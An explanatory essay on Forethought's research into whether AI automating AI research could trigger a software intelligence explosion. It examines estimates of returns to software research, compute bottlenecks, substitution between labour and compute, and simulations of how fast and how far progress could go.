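# How Forethought analyses research bottlenecks in a possible software intelligence explosion

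## The feedback loop and the returns to research

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster, so that progress keeps accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Sceptics have usually replied that hardware would limit the acceleration, because chips take years to design and factories take years to build, and smarter AI would do little to change that. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would avoid this limit by improving AI software, so that progress accelerates while the amount of hardware stays fixed. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including model architectures, training methods, data, and the tools and programs that people build around a trained model.

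In 2025, the research group Forethought published four papers on whether AI systems doing AI research could sharply speed up AI progress without more hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, March) presents the core argument. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, March) compares the software feedback loop with two others that run through hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, April) addresses the objection that scarce computing power would block the process. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Tom Houlden, August) simulates how fast the process would go and how far it would get.

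Research needs computing power for experiments, time to train models, and some way of checking results, as well as researchers. The papers all address whether progress would accelerate or stall if AI made researchers abundant but everything else stayed scarce.

Forethought's analysis starts from ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI systems that can do all the work of AI research and development. This definition doesn't specify how many systems there are, so Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulations that each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much research labour (the thinking work of research, whether people or AI systems do it). Nobody has ASARA yet, but AI systems are getting closer to it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter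 and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that the share of its R&D work AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a developer who halves the computation that a training run needs has doubled its effective compute without buying a chip. Two inputs are complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, because a bakery with one oven gains something from a second baker and almost nothing from a tenth. A software intelligence explosion increases research labour while physical compute stays fixed, so if the two are complements, compute may cap the speed of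 progress. Eth and Davidson's basic model treats labour as the only input, to see whether the loop would run even without that constraint.

### A toy model of the loop

Automation would immediately and greatly increase research labour, because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. Chan and colleagues estimate the increase by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model generates to do a day's worth of human research. That gives about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more computation to run than today's. Eth and Davidson warn that the first ASARA could need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

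But a jump happens once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating is a separate matter, and this is where the toy model comes in.

In the toy model, all AI progress consists of writing papers. The hardware initially runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. Over time, researchers need less compute to run but don't become smarter or faster, so each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many.

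Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second takes 6 and the third takes 18, because the easiest ideas are found first. One researcher needs 2 months for the first doubling, two researchers need 3 months for the second, and four need 4.5 months for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

Now suppose the doublings require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Ideas still get harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce grows. The doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, each three-quarters as long as the last, and the infinite series adds up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Taken literally, this means efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. No real system could do that, since a fixed stock of chips can run only so many distinct algorithms and signals take time to cross it. Doublings would still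 come faster and faster until something outside the model stopped them.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months taken | Result | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Fizzle | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | Acceleration | 1.71 |

The last column shows the returns to software research, r, which is the focus of most of the later debate. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour, meaning all the work ever done in the field, doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the fizzle case, if one paper exists at the outset, the running total of papers goes 1, 3, 9, 27. The total triples each time software doubles, which is 1.58 doublings of research, so r is 1/1.58, or 0.63. In the accelerating case, with four papers at the outset, the total goes 4, 6, 9, 13.5. That is only 0.58 doublings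 of research per doubling of software, so r is 1.71.

In general, one doubling of software requires 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. That is about 35% longer at r = 0.7 and about 37% shorter at r = 3.

Eth and Davidson estimate how long software doublings would take by assuming that the first one after ASARA takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They note that this roughly matches the pace of frontier AI progress when they wrote, including hardware growth, so progress would be fast at first even if it later fizzled out. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

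The simple rule assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one working for ten months. Economists call the failure of that assumption "stepping on toes", and Davidson and Houlden allow for it with an exponent of 0.6 on parallel effort. With that exponent, and still leaving compute aside, each doubling at r = 3 takes 76% as long as the last instead of 63%, and each doubling at r = 0.7 takes about 20% longer than the last instead of 35%. The threshold stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up more gradually above it and slows down more gradually below it.

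### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody has to wait for ASARA to estimate r, because people have been doing AI research for years and software has been improving. One needs a measure of the improvement and a measure of the effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), who in *Estimating Idea Production* fitted a standard equation from growth economics to several kinds of software:

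growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ measures how well research effort works in parallel, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. If AI systems do all the research, I grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves exactly when r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1.

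| Field | Software efficiency doubled every | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | Authors of papers | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | Authors of papers | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |
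| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Irregular | Tests run per day | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) |

The figure for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computation. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, linear programming is a method of optimisation, and Stockfish is a chess engine. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision because it is the field closest to modern AI. They add that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, estimated r for language models to be as high or higher.

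The data are thin. Each field except chess contributes a single data point, the average rate of improvement over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption, under which r had a median of 1 and could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 37. The SAT figure is even less reliable, because its two-year doubling time comes from a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling for hardware. Chess, with 255 observations, is the only field with plenty of data and the only one with a central estimate below 1. Simply dividing the growth of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth of testing gives 2.4, three times the estimate from the full time series, so the estimates for the other fields could have similar errors. For computer vision, the same division gives 1.45, almost the same as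 the published 1.4, but with one data point there is no time series to check it against.

Outside chess, research effort is measured by the number of different people who published papers on the subject. This headcount ignores changes in how good the average researcher is, and it misses people at companies that don't publish. It also depends on how broadly the field is defined. If a young field is defined narrowly, the headcount starts small and grows fast, which lowers the estimate of r, while a broad definition raises it. The 90% ranges don't include the uncertainty from any of these problems.

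Another limitation is that Epoch's computer vision figure describes how efficiently people could *train* a system to a given standard, whereas the loop in the toy model depends on how efficiently the hardware can *run* one. Eth and Davidson reply that the two have improved at similar rates, citing OpenAI's work on image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on one comparison in one field.

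### From 1.4 to "about 1 to 4"

Eth and Davidson think 1.4 is too low because it counts only improvements in training algorithms. Developers also improve a model after its main training, through fine-tuning, better prompting and tools. Anthropic had informally estimated that this work was worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, compared with 2.8-fold for algorithmic efficiency. If the two are about equal, counting both doubles r. New systems can also do things that old ones could not do at all, and Eth and Davidson allow perhaps another factor of two for that. Applying both factors in full would raise 1.4 to 5.6, but their best guess is about 1 to 4, "with high uncertainty".

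The allowance for capability is the less certain of the two adjustments. Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would. Davidson and Houlden later tried to estimate the exchange rate between capability gains and extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and they chose 2. They also cut the post-training factor to 1.45, which brings r to about 4 before they reduce it to account for fixed compute.

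Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the common unit because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli splits r into returns in efficiency, meaning research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already does, and returns in capability, meaning how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, and a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. The paper estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion follows in 49% of simulations. Eth and Davidson start from ASARA, which by definition has no remaining tasks to take over, but this gives them only a weak reply. With no human-only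 tasks left, the outcome in Tadepalli's equations depends on efficiency returns alone, and 1.07 is barely above 1.

Newer estimates in the original style look somewhat more favourable to an explosion. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, obtained central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They use a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and the same r, the same calculation gives about three years.

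The value of r also changes, and it has to reach zero at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson expect those limits to be far off, partly because a human brain uses roughly 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many.

A more immediate problem is that all these figures come from a period when hardware was growing fast. The computation behind the largest AI systems has risen about fourfold a year since 2010. The extra hardware allowed more and bigger experiments while the number of researchers was also growing, so an estimate that counts only researchers attributes the effects of both to them. Erdil and colleagues listed this among the ways their method could go wrong. Chan and colleagues expect it to bias r upward, since some of the best software ideas help mainly at large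 scale. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small ones with a little. Eth and Davidson also raise the problem, writing that without the growth in computing power, "maybe most of the software gains also dry up".

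## Experiments as a second input to research

AI researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works by thinking about it. They train one model with the method and one without, and compare the two. Each comparison uses chips, so a company that went from a thousand researchers to a million would have far more ideas to test on the same hardware. Experiment compute is the computing power used for this testing, as distinct from the power used to run AIs that do research or to train the final model. Eth and Davidson see two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, the shortage of experiment compute and the time it takes to train new models.

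### Ways around the shortage

As algorithms improve, experiments of any given size need less compute, so fixed hardware can run more of them. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, then every researcher with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. But fixed hardware still can't run more near-frontier experiments, whose size is a set fraction, such as 1%, of the largest training run of their time. If the largest run always uses the same chips for the same number of weeks, then an experiment at 1% of its size always needs the same amount of compute.

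Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate. The performance of language models rises quite predictably with training compute, and OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might learn to skip many large experiments. But OpenAI was forecasting how a design it had already chosen would perform at a larger scale. Choosing between designs is harder, because their ranking can change with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. In the example, it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who could do only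 the small run might well drop the design.

Abundant labour could make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, test only the most promising ideas, analyse every result in depth and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. This is the most convincing workaround because it needs only more thinking, but the savings are limited. If half of a company's experiment compute goes to runs that teach it nothing, eliminating that waste doubles the useful compute, but the gain can't be repeated.

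Finally, research could shift towards work that needs little compute, such as prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the tools and programs around a trained model). Eth and Davidson even raise the possibility that AI researchers would abandon machine learning and design systems explicitly, as in the early decades of AI.

Eth and Davidson see two reasons for doubt. Working around a shortage takes effort that researchers with plenty of compute would spend on something else, so progress could slow even if it didn't stop. Researchers may also have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales. They therefore lower their best guess for r, the returns to software research, from a range of about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which has the threshold of 1 in the middle. They give no calculation for this cut. They would go lower if progress needs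 large experiments and higher if prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot.

### A model with two inputs

Davidson and Houlden include experiment compute explicitly in their model, which has three equations:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is the total research input, which combines research labour, L, with experiment compute, C. The simpler model already had λ, for parallel effort, and β, for ideas getting harder to find. The new parameter, α, is the weight of labour relative to compute. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.5, assuming that labour accounts for half of software progress. The constants a, b, c and d only fix the units and the starting pace. The third equation creates a feedback loop by making labour proportional to the level of software.

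The second equation is a Cobb-Douglas function. With α at 0.5 and compute fixed, each doubling of labour multiplies R by 1.41. Fixed compute therefore slows progress but never caps it, because enough extra labour can always make up for the lack of extra compute. Other functions do impose a cap, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their choice of function is an important assumption.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Growth accelerates if λα exceeds β, so r is now λα/β. Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. If labour were the only input, α would be 1 and r would be 2.4.

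Including compute as an input to research also makes any acceleration more gradual. Each doubling of software takes 2^(λα(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At r = 3, each takes 87% as long as the last, compared with 76% when labour is the only input.

### How r gets to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden reach their median for r by adjusting the computer vision estimate five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
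|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Developers improve models after training | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 | Ratio of two doubling times for image recognition |
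| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | 1.2 | Assumed steady decline towards physical limits |

Only the step from 4 to 3 deals with the number of experiments, and it is a judgment, not a measurement. Davidson and Houlden reason that growing compute let researchers run more experiments of any fixed size each year, which must have helped. But they consider near-frontier experiments the most important, and the number of those didn't grow with compute, because the largest training runs grew too. Post-training work depends less on large experiments anyway. They weigh these points and reduce the figure by a quarter.

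Under their equations, with α at 0.5, cutting r from 4 to 3 is right if useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as research labour during the years behind the estimate. If experiment compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, it was responsible for half of the measured progress, and r should fall to 2. If *useful* experiment compute didn't grow at all, r should stay at 4.

This matters because the final figure is close to 1. If r fell to 2 at this step, the remaining adjustments would bring it to about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden let r range from a third of their median to three times it (0.4 to 3.6), which gives a 58% chance that progress accelerates at first. With a median of 0.8, the same method would give about 40%.

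The next step, from 3 to 1.7, is larger and is partly supported by data. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time for computer vision to OpenAI's 16-month estimate. OpenAI measured the compute needed to match one fixed level of performance, which leaves out most of the gains that appear only at larger scales.

Davidson has since argued that algorithms which work best at large scale probably wouldn't slow a software intelligence explosion significantly. How much they inflate r depends on how one measures progress, and Davidson guesses that AI companies measure it every few months, when the scale of training has had little time to change. That may be true of companies' internal figures, but the 1.4 at the top of the table comes from a decade of published research, so the cut could still be right for it.

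For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits and that r declines steadily to zero on the way there. They expect progress before ASARA to use up three of the ten.

### The initial jump

ASARA would also give progress a one-off boost. Davidson and Houlden assume 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast. The extra researchers get in one another's way and share the same compute, so they speed up progress by a factor of only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Faster thinking is also limited by compute but doesn't cause crowding, so it gives a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplied together, the two make progress about 15 times as fast. If faster thinking were worth no more than extra researchers, the boost would be only 900^0.3, or 7.7.

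They compare this with what AI researchers expect. In one set of interviews, five researchers estimated how much ASARA would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to hardware, so they double the mean to get 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated the separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and more use of small experiments, the combined figure for software was 28.

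*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, asked researchers a different question. They said that with a tenth of the compute they would progress 40% more slowly. From this and some other assumptions, *AI 2027* calculated that ASARA would make software progress 21 times as fast. The answer suggests that researchers think they depend less on compute than the simple equation behind the 15-fold figure implies, since in that equation a tenth of the compute slows progress by 68%. But a tenfold cut is modest compared with the one under ASARA, where each unit of research labour would have 900 times less compute, and nobody has tried to do frontier research with so little.

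Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. Their median is lower than most of the estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time ASARA arrives. Few people answered, and all of them were guessing about something they had never seen, so the wide range seems more trustworthy than the median.

### Three years of progress in one

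The simulations also need a limit on how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden place it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first ASARA in training efficiency. They assume that ASARA will take about 10^28 operations to train, compared with 10^24 for a human's lifetime of learning, and estimate how far a better learner could surpass the brain. Some of the largest estimated gains come from the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb for language models. It implies that the brain has far too many connections for the amount of data it receives. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this part of the estimate, pointing out in the organisation's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that it implies the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

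Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%. "Progress" here means the combined gains from hardware and software at 2020 to 2024 rates. After ASARA, all progress has to come from software, so three years of progress means six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. The simulations leave out any pause for people to understand the results, make systems safe or assess legal risks.

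At the median values, the feedback loop contributes little. Software had been doubling every three months, and an eightfold jump in pace cuts that to about 11 days. The pace then rises for nearly three months, but it peaks only about a sixth above its level just after the jump and declines as r falls below 1. The first year brings about 3.3 years of progress, slightly less than if the pace just after the jump had continued. Starting with r at 0.8 instead of 1.2 still gives about 1.9 years. The forecast of three years of progress in one year therefore depends at least as much on the size of the initial jump as on whether r is above 1. Ten years of progress in one year would require both distant limits and returns that stay favourable for a long way towards them.

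Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year was almost unchanged at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to this version's more optimistic values for r and for the distance to the limits, which it uses because it starts earlier. Allowing for the time to retrain models changed the results very little.

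### A larger cut for compute

Ho and Whitfill think that fixed compute should reduce r much more. They use the same Cobb-Douglas form but with weights of about two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour. They base these weights on spending, because in a competitive market an input's share of the budget should match how much it contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a broader definition of R&D gives about 75%. Two-thirds is roughly the middle of the two estimates.

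With compute fixed, only labour's one-third share counts, so r falls by a factor of three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold.

They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth after 2022. Compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Weighting the two inputs by their shares gives an r of just under 1 even before the cut, and about 0.3 after it. This estimate counts compute directly, but it ignores what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere. Those researchers' numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly, so leaving them out would make r look too low.

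The budget argument is a reasonable way to choose the weight of compute, and better than assuming a half. But it describes how companies divide their money when researchers are scarce and expensive, which ASARA would change. The treatment of capability gains and post-training is also in dispute. Davidson and Houlden nearly triple r to allow for them, while Ho and Whitfill's figures leave them out. Dividing 4 by 3 gives about 1.3, which is still above 1. Davidson and Houlden's own later adjustments then bring that down to about 0.5.

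### What Anthropic's speed-up can test

There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research in practice. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

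METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The speed-up is already large under Davidson and Houlden's accounting. If software and compute each supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, doubling the overall rate of progress would require software progress three times as fast as before. That is within their range for ASARA, which Anthropic doesn't have.

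But the forecast is about what happens when AI does all the research, and people at Anthropic still do part of it. Suppose AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would go five times as fast, however many AI systems the company ran, until AI could take over the last fifth. So a modest speed-up today doesn't rule out a much larger one later. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, similarly points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa's models still imply that a researcher's output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

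Experiment compute biases the comparison in the other direction. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but a company can also increase its experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. In Tadepalli's equation, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both makes it 100% faster. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

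That extra compute wouldn't be available in a software intelligence explosion. Labour would also have to grow several hundredfold, and evidence from a period when both inputs grew together can't establish whether the 0.55 figure would still apply after that much growth.

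## Can research labour make up for fixed compute?

With the Cobb-Douglas function that Davidson and Houlden chose, enough research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had already argued against assuming this. They think research needs both thinking and experimental data, and that the two are probably complements. If so, a software-driven acceleration would last only until the company ran short of compute and had to get more chips.

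Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of how well labour can replace compute in AI research, so they looked at other industries. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Two inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. According to Erdil and Barnett, with a value that low, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

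Erdil and Barnett had some evidence from research itself. Of the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but leaves open whether labour can replace them. They also pointed out that software libraries and coding assistants had automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. That point now looks weak, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast by late 2026. Erdil and Barnett admitted that all their evidence was low-quality, and concluded only that people should treat an explosion as unlikely by default.

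### A ceiling on speed

Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* restates it with a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour. α is now the weight on compute rather than labour, but Davidson sets it at 0.5, so the change makes no difference yet. The substitution parameter, ρ, describes how well labour can replace compute.

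K and L both equal 1 today, so Y does too. If K stays at 1 while L grows, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the expression in brackets shrinks towards 0.5. The pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ), but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function and there is no ceiling. The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's.

| Growth in research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
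|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Progress could then never be more than about six times as fast as today, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow again once it got near that ceiling. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

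### Davidson's reasons for a higher ρ

Davidson replies, in part, that these estimates reveal little about AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas ASARA would raise the ratio of labour to compute several hundredfold. Most also cover short periods, but over the long run the Cobb-Douglas function fits economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways of producing that suit a new balance of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might adapt research to a new balance in days or weeks.

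These are good reasons to distrust a figure of −0.4, but the true value could as easily be lower as higher. The long-run evidence comes largely from economies in which workers were getting more equipment, whereas compute per researcher would collapse in a software intelligence explosion. Finding out which low-compute methods work may also take a lot of experiments.

The estimates also count workers without regard to how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. That is slightly above the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, so under that ceiling superhuman researchers would speed up progress no more than the best humans could. But the survey had only eight respondents,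 and the formula can treat one brilliant researcher as many ordinary ones. More brilliant researchers would raise the ceiling only if they helped a company learn more from the same compute.

A more fundamental reply is that more efficient software reduces the compute needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers, so neither input is fixed. Doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling disappears. With the median values in the August model, r would rise back from 1.2 to 2.4, as if labour were the only input.

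The sceptic answers that researchers need near-frontier experiments, and that better software doesn't let them run more of these. Davidson thinks that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress would already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet progress hadn't slowed.

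But the world total may be the wrong measure. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that a company that spends a hundred times as much on each model can also spend a hundred times as much on experiments. Growing hardware may also have sustained measured progress without many new experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the gain might come from scaling up a handful of innovations whose benefits depend on scale. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a key crux is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones.

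Davidson sets a lower limit for ρ by judging the ceilings directly. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". A ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running smaller experiments, so estimates from manufacturing might well exaggerate the bottleneck. But the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply say it is low.

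The value of ρ implied by a given ceiling also depends on α, which Davidson treats as less important. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, which makes the ceiling 1.5^(−1/ρ), or only 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. With that weight, a ceiling of at least 30 would require ρ to be above about −0.12.

Davidson gives the most weight to the argument that there are several ways to improve AI and only one of them has to work without much compute. In the CES function, a shortage of either input limits output. But a company could choose whichever workaround, such as small experiments or scaffolding, made the best use of abundant labour. Companies with plenty of chips have had little reason to develop low-compute methods, so past results may well understate what those methods can do. However, a method has to keep producing gains over several orders of magnitude, and the options aren't independent.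 If results from small models are misleading at large scale, better-designed small experiments will be misleading too.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. At the pace Davidson and Houlden later assumed, with software doubling every three months, that growth would normally take about four years. Their August forecast gives a 57% chance of fitting six years' worth of software improvement into one. If the two papers measure software in the same way, the later forecast is much more optimistic, which must be partly because it sets ρ at 0.

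### How late the bottleneck arrives

Davidson argues that within this range compute would matter little early on, and a lot only once labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. For the speed of progress, this is roughly right at first. With ten times the labour, progress is 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 2.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. But with a thousand times the labour, it is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. That gap is already large, and ASARA would bring nearly a thousandfold increase in labour as soon as it arrived.

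Acceleration suffers sooner than speed does. It depends on how much the *next* doubling of labour adds, and with a negative ρ each doubling adds less than the one before. Under the CES function with equal weights, a 1% increase in labour initially raises research input by 0.5%. After labour has grown by a factor of L, the figure is L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ) per cent, and r falls in proportion. It reaches 1, and acceleration stops, when labour has grown by a factor of

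(2r₀ − 1)^(−1/ρ)

where r₀ is the value of r at the start. Davidson and Houlden don't give this formula. It comes from replacing the Cobb-Douglas function in their model with the CES function and holding everything else constant.

| Value of r at the start | Growth in labour before acceleration stops, ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 29-fold | 5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 3 | 10 million-fold | 3,000-fold | 56-fold |

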